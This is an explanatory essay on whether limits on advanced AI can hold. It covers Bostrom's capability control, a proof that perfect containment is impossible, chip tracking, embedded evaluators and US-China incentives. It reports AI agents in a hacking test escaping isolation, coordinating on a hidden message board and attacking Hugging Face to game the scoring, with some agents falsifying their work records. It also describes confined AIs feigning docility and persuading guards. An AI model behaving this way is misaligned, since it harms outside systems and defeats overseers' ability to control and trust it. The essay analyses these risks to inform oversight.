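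Bostrom considers capability control a short-term measure, according to *Superintelligence 20*, part of an online reading group's notes on his book *Superintelligence*. He expects a superintelligence to get around such controls eventually. A confined system has to communicate with somebody to be useful, and it could manipulate that person. Shortform's *Regulation of AI*, a summary of the book, explains that the system would probably realize it was confined and might act docile or dumb to put the researchers at ease. The researchers could insist on approving every change to its code, but eventually they would not understand the code well enough to judge the changes. A system that works for rewards might take control of whatever issues them.

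In 2002 Yudkowsky tested whether a confined AI could persuade a human guard to release it, playing the AI himself in typed conversations. The first two people who played the guard agreed to let him out. He kept the conversations secret, so outsiders can't tell why he succeeded, but Alfonseca and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that even a system that only answers questions could persuade people to release it.

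*Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading group, adds that a tightly controlled system may fall behind an unrestricted one built by somebody less careful. Capability control, like slowing down AI research, would then give people time to find a better solution but wouldn't be one itself.

People would need that time to get the system's aims right. They could try too early, when the system is simple and may be unable to understand what people value, or too late, when it is superintelligent and might resist any attempt to change its aims.

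Bostrom's worry applies only if the system has some aim that the limits obstruct. Without one, it would have no reason to look for a way out, and fairly weak limits might be enough. But developers can't yet confirm what a system's aims are, so the limits have to be strong enough to hold even if those aims conflict with them.

### A proof that no checker can be perfect

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that perfect containment is mathematically impossible. They define containment as stopping a system whenever it would cause harm and letting it run otherwise. Their proof relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of predicting whether a program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can predict this correctly for every program and input.

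The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect checker. Given any program and its input, the checker always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Choose any program, T, and any input for it. T only computes, with no connection to the outside world, so it can't harm anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program that runs T on that input and then, once T has finished, does something harmful.
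4. Give the new program to the checker. If T finishes, the harmful step follows, so the correct answer is "harmful". If T runs forever, the program never reaches the harmful step, so the correct answer is "harmless".
5. The checker's answer therefore reveals whether T finishes. Because T could be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So no perfect checker can exist.

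Suppose, for example, that T tests whole numbers one at a time for an exception to some mathematical conjecture, and stops if it finds one. To determine whether the new program is harmful, the checker would have to settle the conjecture, and a perfect checker would have to settle every conjecture of this kind.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to superintelligence by assuming that such a system could run any program and that at least one thing it could do would harm people. A perfect checker for that system would therefore have to work perfectly on every program.

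### How far the proof reaches

The proof in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* is valid, but it rules out much less than the title suggests. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research center on existential risk, points out that the proof is about all possible programs, while engineers need to know about a particular one. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. Similarly, researchers have proved that particular programs, including an operating system, work as designed.

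CSER also argues that a superintelligence wouldn't need to run arbitrary programs, so its developers could design it to be easier to check. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They write that such proofs are available only for very restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling, whereas a system meant to deal with epidemics or poverty would need the state of the world as its input. They have a point about today's models, since nobody can read billions of weights the way an engineer reads code. CSER accepts that complex AI may be very hard to predict in practice, even if no theorem rules out predicting it.

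The proof requires the checker to be right both when it stops a program and when it lets one run. A safe checker is easy to write if it may also stop harmless programs, since it could stop everything. A more useful one would allow only what it could show to be safe, which is the principle behind Utah's short list of acne treatments. If an agent proposed 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and the checker could clear 700 of the harmless ones, it would block all 10 harmful actions and 290 harmless ones. But a more capable agent would probably propose more plans too complicated to clear, and its owner would be under growing pressure to let them through.

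Real computers are also finite, so Turing's result doesn't strictly apply to them. A computer with *n* bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2^*n* possible states. If it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever, so in principle a checker could run it that long and see whether it stops. This doesn't help in practice, because just 300 bits allow about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

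No general test can catch every harmful program without also stopping some harmless ones, so a law requiring such a test would be impossible to satisfy. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that the best people could achieve in practice is a very small error rate. Even a small rate can matter when there are many attempts. If a checker missed one harmful action in a million, a thousand agents making a thousand attempts each would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one past it.

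The proof holds however intelligent the program or its checker is. The harmful program could be a few lines long, and a superintelligent checker would fail as surely as a human one. The proof therefore gives no reason to think that action limits get weaker as AI becomes more capable. It also gives no reason to prefer capability limits, because a related result, Rice's theorem, implies that no general test can tell from a program's code whether the program is superintelligent. To find out whether capable systems get around limits, people have to observe what those systems do.

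### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve data, called a flag, as proof. It was told that it could use only one specified weakness and would fail if it used any other approach. OpenAI also relied on isolation, intending the agents to work separately and without internet access.

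Limits on action did not hold when AI agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that were already using the board beforehand.

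The agents' main motive seems to have been to cheat on the test. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs can't be broken into in the specified way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked and fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the effort didn't improve their scores.

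Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that "we should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, but it continued after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Some refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

The instructions failed even though the agents understood them. The agents discussed the rule about the specified weakness at length, and many looked for ways to appear to have followed it. About 7% of the agents METR studied falsified part of the record of their own work, though apparently only in small experiments. A plan that depends on agents obeying the law could fail in the same way, because an agent that can interpret a statute may still look for a way to break it unnoticed.

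The isolation failed because the agents needed a shared internal service to install software, and that service had flaws OpenAI didn't know about. After the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the company closed a route it had found and rebuilt the service, which also erased an earlier message board. On the day the rebuild was finished, agents regained internet access and set up another board.

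The isolation also had to withstand many agents working together. They divided the work and shared what they found, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

The incident is weaker evidence about limits that a company enforces with all its safeguards. OpenAI hadn't applied the protections it uses for customers, and the monitors it had built to read agents' reasoning weren't running on these tests. In later experiments, the tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. That figure comes from OpenAI, and METR's investigation didn't cover how well the safeguards worked. The test was also unusual because it told agents to hack and gave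 many of them a task they couldn't complete honestly.

The incident also cannot show what a superintelligence would do. A more capable system might have better aims and never try to break its limits. But if a barrier fails against today's agents, it would presumably also fail against a more capable system that was equally willing to break it. A barrier that holds today may not hold later, since it may have a flaw that only a better hacker would find. The hundredfold improvement is therefore encouraging for current models but is weak evidence about much stronger ones. OpenAI has since strengthened its isolation and monitoring, but it paused training again in September after an agent escaped from a sandbox.

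### How institutions restrict experts

Supporters of action limits can answer that people routinely restrict experts who know more than they do. A hospital's managers can't perform heart surgery, but they can require the surgeon to confirm the patient's identity, have a nurse count the instruments and report every death. Bank supervisors often know less about a trade than the trader does. Amodei cites the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees as a precedent for putting outside evaluators inside AI companies.

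Rules that limit what an expert may do don't require anyone to outthink the expert. Many divide a job so that nobody can do it alone. The British bank Barings collapsed in 1995 because it had let one trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson, both make trades and oversee the records of them, which allowed him to hide losses of more than £800 million. An independent clerk who knew far less about trading than Leeson could have exposed him by checking the records against the bank's cash.

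The economist Robin Hanson extends this reasoning to AI. According to *Superintelligence 13*, he thinks it matters less whether AIs have the right values than whether they live under the institutions that keep the peace among people. He thinks people trust their neighbors because of those institutions, not because they are confident their neighbors share their values.

Several weak barriers can also add up to a strong one. If five barriers each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently, only one attempt in 100,000 gets through. *Risks and mitigation strategies*, a paper on confined AI systems that only answer questions, accepts that people remain vulnerable to manipulation by such systems but argues that developers can add many layers of precaution.

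The calculation depends on how many attempts the agents make and whether the barriers are independent. If 700 agents each made 1,000 attempts, they would get through about seven times on average. If breaking one barrier gave an agent the means to disable the other four, one attempt in ten would succeed. In July, the agents used different weaknesses in one shared service to communicate and to reach the internet, so the barriers against both depended on that service.

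The comparison with human experts fails when the system is better than people at nearly everything. A hospital that doubts its surgeon can ask another surgeon, but no person could match a superintelligence, so its overseers would have to rely on other AI systems, which might side with the one they were checking. OpenAI found that its agents readily adopted goals from one another. Bostrom considered whether several superintelligences would keep each other's power in check, but as Shortform notes, he warned that this wouldn't guarantee that any of them acted in humanity's interest.

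Institutions also depend on what people stand to lose. Leeson went to prison, and the prospect of prison deters other traders. Some of OpenAI's agents gave up their own chance of success to help the group, so it's unclear what would deter an agent. Surgeons also differ from one another, so a plot involving 700 of them would almost certainly reach somebody who would report it. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model, and the refusals among them were too few to stop it.

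The record of human institutions therefore best supports limiting the actions of AI that is better than people at one job, or only somewhat better at many. It also supports rules that a barrier can enforce without anyone judging the system's reasons, such as a cap on spending. It gives little reason to expect the same barriers to contain a general superintelligence. Several barriers may at least delay systems between these extremes. OpenAI's agents posted their first unauthorized message on May 12 and didn't gain administrator access to one of the company's research clusters until July 19, so OpenAI had more than two months to notice and stop them.

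## Could breaches be detected and stopped?

OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had reached the internet from its own computers. Inspectors enforcing a limit would have a harder job, because they would be checking other people's computers and some of the owners might be hiding something. They would be more likely to find a large data center, which is hard to conceal, than a better training method, which may fit in a few lines of code.

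### Counting the chips

Very few companies can make the specialized chips used to train frontier models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) names TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung as examples. Inspectors at their factories could record every AI chip made, and a registry could track each one from buyer to buyer.

The MIRI draft agreement, which Scher helped to write, would track new chips in roughly this way. To find chips already sold, Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police combine supply records, compulsory reports, whistleblower tips, short-notice inspections and electricity data. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need around 7 megawatts before cooling, as much as several thousand homes. The draft lets anyone keep 16 unmonitored, which need about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home electric-car charger. Electricity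 records could therefore help expose a frontier data center but not a small laboratory.

Governments could also require location checks on chips. A server at a known location would send a chip a message that only that chip could answer, and time the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. Mowshowitz lists three bills among Amodei's requests to Congress, and one of them, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of location check on export-controlled chips. If an owner disconnected a chip, inspectors would know it was missing but couldn't tell where it was.

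Smugglers have already moved chips on a large scale. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If each did 10^15 useful operations per second, 140,000 chips working together would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about two hours. The smuggled chips presumably went to many buyers, so no single buyer had that much computing power, but the figure shows how many chips can disappear from official records. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Its members had relabeled some of the chips with the name of a fake company.

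These cases show how export controls fail when the buyers' government has little reason to enforce them. Under the MIRI draft, China would be enforcing the rules too, and inspectors could compare what a factory shipped with what the buyer had. That would make new smuggling harder, but it wouldn't reveal chips that disappeared before inspectors began counting, and more disappear every year that governments wait.

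Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. A data center that seems to be answering customers' questions might be training a new model. The MIRI draft would at first give inspectors continuing physical access, until engineers had developed tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips. Software can also look for patterns in power draw and memory use, much as cloud companies look for customers who secretly mine cryptocurrency. Training by reinforcement learning is harder to detect this way, because the model spends much of it attempting tasks, which uses the chips in much the same way as ordinary work for customers.

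### Evaluators inside the companies

Monitoring computer chips wouldn't show whether Anthropic was keeping to its 14-day wait, because the rule depends on which model is doing what research. Someone has to look inside the company to check that, so Amodei considers embedded evaluators essential to verifying any promise to slow down. They would check that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its models and how it trained them.

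Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Evaluators who see only the final version also can't tell whether a company's monitors cover everything its staff do with the model, and the model may recognize that it is being tested.

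Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access on October 15, 2026. Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

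OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training gave models an incentive to work secretly against the company, whether any have tried, and whether anyone would notice. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organizations but says the access falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

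The harshest criticism concerns Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No." METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties could not legally audit a company. In his view, METR also has too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given them.

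The last point is the most serious. American bank supervisors work for the government, and their agencies can order a bank to stop a practice whether or not the bank invited them in. Even that power may not be enough. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. Supervisors had found many of the faults in time, but the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that they had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough.

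### What METR could establish

METR's recent work at Anthropic is the best test so far of what outsiders can learn. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) set out a chain of claims about whether its models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. Anthropic considered the models unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive faults that nobody had noticed. If they did have such faults, it thought its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

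In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

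So outsiders could find weaknesses in the company's argument, and access to private material changed their view of its monitoring. But they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they had little chance of discovering anything Anthropic had overlooked or hidden. The risk is also low mainly because the models are weak, so the outsiders' conclusion will become outdated as the models improve.

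METR had much more access for its next assessment, which covered a different part of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The public can't fully check this judgment because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

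The terms of these engagements differ considerably:

| Assessment | What the evaluators could see | What the company could remove |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The company's internal risk report | Anything, including the whole review; Anthropic redacted nothing |
| METR's November assessments of Anthropic | The private risk report and extensive other data | Non-public information; METR could disclose that redactions had occurred |
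| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it was unfavorable |

More access didn't remove METR's uncertainty either. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. If a law banned AI that sped up research beyond a certain point, evaluators with excellent access might still disagree about whether a company had broken the law.

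Preparing for outside scrutiny can expose a breach that an internal search missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff gathering material for METR found records the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, of which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no others as serious. That is reassuring, although it relies on one of Anthropic's own models to judge the evidence.

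Evaluators can also test whether a company would notice a breach. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several new weaknesses, as a METR employee had at Anthropic in March. If two people can find such weaknesses in three weeks, a company's claim that its monitoring has detected nothing wrong is weak evidence that no breach has occurred.

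Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. It works best against mistakes and self-deception. A company determined to break a limit could keep the forbidden project away from the evaluators, who would then need an employee's help or records of the company's chips to find it.

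### Looking for forbidden research

Compute caps become less effective as algorithms improve, so the MIRI draft would also ban some research. Research is much harder to monitor than training. Scher lists 28 ways to enforce such a ban or check compliance with it, but doesn't say exactly which research governments should forbid.

Most new ideas need experiments, but these are often fairly small. Scher cites a study of the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For about half of them, the developers had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, or around 10^21 operations in total. Eight chips running at 10^15 operations per second each would do that much in a day and a half. The MIRI draft would let people keep 16 of these chips without monitoring, and Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of eight.

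However, many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A hidden laboratory would eventually need a much bigger cluster to test its ideas and make full use of them. Scher would have inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored chips. If the code contained an important method that nobody had published or declared, they would investigate where it came from. These inspections could stop a small laboratory from using its discovery in a large known data center, but not in a large secret one. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem.

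The small number of experts makes the search easier. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of how many people matter to frontier research. Inspectors could interview them, and governments could reward whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families.

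Informants are most useful against projects that need many people. Suppose each member of a secret project had a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 50 people would have about a 64% chance of being exposed within the year, compared with about 10% for a project with five.

AI is likely to make secret projects smaller. Scher expects AI systems to do much, perhaps all, of the research by the time an agreement takes effect. A project would then need computing power but few experts, so fewer people could report it. Automation would also help inspectors, who could monitor AI systems far more closely than they could decently monitor people. Software could scan all the inputs and outputs of a company's models for signs of forbidden research. But users might disguise their requests, and the scan would cover only models running on chips that inspectors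 already knew about.

Inspections of AI developers would have some legal precedents. The United States has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff, and it lets any member state request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another. No member has ever requested one, which suggests that governments may hesitate to accuse one another even when a treaty allows it.

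A ban could slow research without catching everyone. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because investors would withdraw and most researchers would obey the law. If better algorithms had been cutting the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, and progress slowed in proportion to effort, a tenfold reduction would take about 21 years at the 10% level instead of two. Scher calls his estimate speculative, and it depends on credible enforcement. The calculation also assumes that human effort still determines the rate of progress, which could stop being true if a few people had many capable AI systems doing the research.

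Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower programs pose little risk of this, but searches, interviews and monitoring of researchers' computers pose much more. The more research AI can do in secret with a few chips, the more intrusive an effective search would have to be.

### Published weights and copied abilities

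With open-weight models, inspectors may know exactly what has happened and still be unable to reverse it. Nobody can recall published weights, because people may already have copied them to private disks in many countries. Stolen weights are just as hard to recover, and Scher doubts that AI companies' security could withstand a well-resourced government.

Governments could try to control the chips that run the model, but a powerful model may not need many. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. The MIRI draft leaves sixteen H100s unmonitored, and together they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so someone could run R1 on them. This matters little for R1, because the draft would let people keep using existing models, but it would matter much more if an open-weight model of similar size could do AI research by itself.

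Scher considers making chips that run only approved models. The closest precedent is copy-protection software for films and music, which he notes has a poor record. A rule on dangerous open-weight models would therefore have to take effect before publication, while the developer still had the only copy.

Distillation can spread a model's abilities even if its weights remain secret. The copier sends a stronger model many questions, saves the answers and trains another model on them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, no more than an ordinary heavy user might have, so the pattern becomes suspicious only when somebody connects the accounts.

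In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, 2026). Distillation isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors. Chinese officials have defended it as a standard technique (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters, 2026). One American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor among several.

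These are accusations, and nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributed to any particular model. The accusations suggest that companies can detect large campaigns, but perhaps only after their models have given millions of answers. Closing the accounts then prevents further copying but does not remove what the other model has already learned.

Distillation also weakens compute caps, because a model trained below the cap can acquire some of the abilities of one trained far above it. Inspectors could look for AI-generated text in the training data, as Scher suggests, but the methods for proving which data a company used aren't ready. Limiting the strongest models would help more, since copiers would have weaker models to learn from. Keeping the strongest models inside the companies that built them would also help more, but outsiders would then find it harder to see what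 those models could do.

### Punishing harm or preventing it

Finding a breach is useful only if somebody can respond to it. Fines are the simplest response, but they have to be very large to deter a company that doesn't expect to be caught. If an illegal training run would earn a company $10 billion, and the company thinks it has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $50 billion for the expected loss to be larger than the gain. Few companies could pay that much, which is one reason to threaten the people in charge with prison, as the Sanders–Casar bill would.

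Prosecutors would also have to prove what those people knew. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act made chief executives personally certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher proposes a similar rule for AI companies, under which at least five employees from different divisions would regularly certify that their company had no forbidden research under way or planned. He admits this wouldn't stop a highly competent cheat. But it would make it harder for executives to claim ignorance, and it would give several people a personal reason to ask questions.

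California's case against OpenAI is an example of using the law after harm has occurred. The state sued on November 16, 2026, four months after the attack on Hugging Face. It alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed the attack, so the state didn't need inspectors to discover it.

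A successful suit could cost OpenAI money and give its competitors a reason to improve their safeguards. But it would come too late to prevent the attack, and no company could have paid for all the harm if agents had shut down hospitals across a continent. Mowshowitz and Amodei both want to keep this kind of liability but think it can't ensure safety without regulation.

A shutdown order falls between punishment and prevention. A regulator could order a company to stop running a model that had already caused harm, before it caused more. Inspectors could confirm that the company had obeyed if the model ran on monitored chips. The order would have much less effect if the agents had copied the model elsewhere or the company had published its weights.

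Blocking a training run in advance requires a much faster system than a court. With 10,000 chips that each do 10^15 useful operations per second, a company would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 in about 28 hours. An inspector visiting monthly would almost certainly arrive too late. The company would have to get approval before starting, and the monitored data center would need a way to halt unapproved runs automatically. A secret cluster of 160 such chips would take more than two months to reach the same limit, which would give investigators time to find it. The sites that could break the limit fastest are therefore also the easiest to find, and governments could put controls on them in advance.

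Evaluators currently report too slowly to help stop a breach. METR published its view of Anthropic's July 15 models 113 days after that date, saying they might have crossed an early warning threshold. The longest waiting period Amodei has proposed is 90 days, so it would have ended by then unless an agency had extended it. Evaluators who work at a company every day should be able to raise concerns sooner, but neither METR nor Apollo can order a company to stop. Inspectors at American nuclear plants, by contrast, work for an agency that can shut down a reactor.

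A domestic regulator could not order a foreign government to stop a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues propose that if a state refuses to stop one, the coalition should impose sanctions, visa bans and export controls, and disrupt the project if necessary.

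## Would rival states and companies accept a limit?

Sanctions work only if strong countries impose them, so a worldwide limit needs at least the United States and China to accept it. The usual reason to doubt that they will is the race argument, that whoever stops loses to whoever doesn't, so nobody stops. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes a version from Anthropic's June report: "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead."

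### The race as a game

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to stop or continue building more capable AI. The table uses invented numbers to show how well each combination of choices turns out for A.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0 | −15 |
| A continues | 10 | −5 |

A does better by continuing whatever B does. If B stops, A gains 10 instead of 0, and if B continues, A loses 5 instead of 15. B faces the same choice, so both continue and each loses 5, although neither would have lost anything if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

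An agreement with inspections can change the result. Suppose both sides have agreed to stop, secret cheating gains a country 10, and getting caught costs it 30. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth on average:

10(1 − p) − 30p = 10 − 40p

Cheating is therefore worthwhile only when the chance of detection is below 25%. At 10% the cheater gains 6 on average, and at 40% it loses 6. For other gains and losses, the break-even chance of detection is the gain from undetected cheating divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from being caught.

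The gain from cheating depends on how much a head start is worth. If AI systems could do all AI research, a few secret months might produce a lead that nobody could close. If that made the gain 40, cheating would be worthwhile at up to a 57% chance of detection. But if rivals could soon copy the new model through distillation, the gain might be only 5, and a 15% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating.

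The penalty for cheating depends on whether other countries are able and willing to hurt the cheater. A country that makes its own chips has less to fear from export controls, and a country that already had a superintelligence might not fear sanctions at all. If the penalty fell to 15, inspectors would need a 40% chance of finding the project.

The chance of detection depends heavily on how many people work on the project. If each member again had a 2% yearly chance of reporting a secret project, cheating would be worth the risk with a team of five but not with a team of 50.

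Inspections also reassure countries that have no wish to cheat. In the table, A loses 15 if it stops while B secretly continues, but only 5 in an open race. A should therefore abandon the agreement if it thinks the chance that B is cheating is more than one in three, even if B is complying.

The race argument also depends on winning being good for the winner. Suppose a secretly built superintelligence might destroy the country that built it, a loss we count as 100. If B had stopped, A would then lose on average by continuing once the chance of disaster was above about 9%, even with no inspectors. A might still continue if it expected B to, since stopping alone wouldn't remove the danger. But if each believed the other would stop, neither would have a reason to cheat. Convincing governments that the danger is real could therefore help an agreement as much as better inspections would, but only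 if both were convinced.

### What Washington and Beijing will accept

The US government has become more willing to talk to China about AI, but not to limit how capable AI becomes. On September 22, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects" attempts to regulate AI globally and that it was leading China "by a lot", according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Later that week, Trump hosted Xi at the White House, and the two agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

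The White House said the United States and China had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But the Chinese government called it AI in its own statement (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

Berkowitz notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington could explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But Washington would have to know about the break-in first, and OpenAI was slow to notice even its own agents' escape.

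By November the agenda had broadened. Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Euronews reported that day that Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

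Trump and Xi did agree to one limit on what AI may do. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said both sides accepted that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is broader than the 2024 affirmation by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also easier to accept than a limit on capability, because neither president wants to lose command of his own forces. In a war, either side could be tempted to break it if machines could react faster without a human involved.

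China objects partly to slowing down at all and partly to doing so on American terms. When Amodei proposed a slowdown in a September essay, he also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). A foreign ministry spokesperson warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI (People's Daily, 2026, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*). Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate were trying to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

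Beijing worries about AI, though not always about the same things as the United States. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security listed six principal risks, including a threat to the political regime. *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) reports that China also updated its own framework for AI risks. It quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

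Some senior Chinese advisers oppose slowing AI development, no matter who proposes it. "Development is paramount," Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on December 2. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy rather than hold the technology back. Gao doesn't set policy, but his view fits what the Chinese government has said. Beijing would probably accept common safety rules and some limits on what AI may do long before it accepted a ceiling on capability.

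### The United Nations and the G20

Altman asked the UN Security Council on September 23 for shared international standards. He said no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He also wanted quick, accurate reporting of incidents and secure channels for governments and companies to share them.

Altman denied that competition forced OpenAI to be reckless, and said the company had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. ABC News pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models in the week after their leaders first called for pacing. The releases make Altman's promise harder for a rival to rely on, though they don't prove him wrong, since a company can slow its research and still release finished models.

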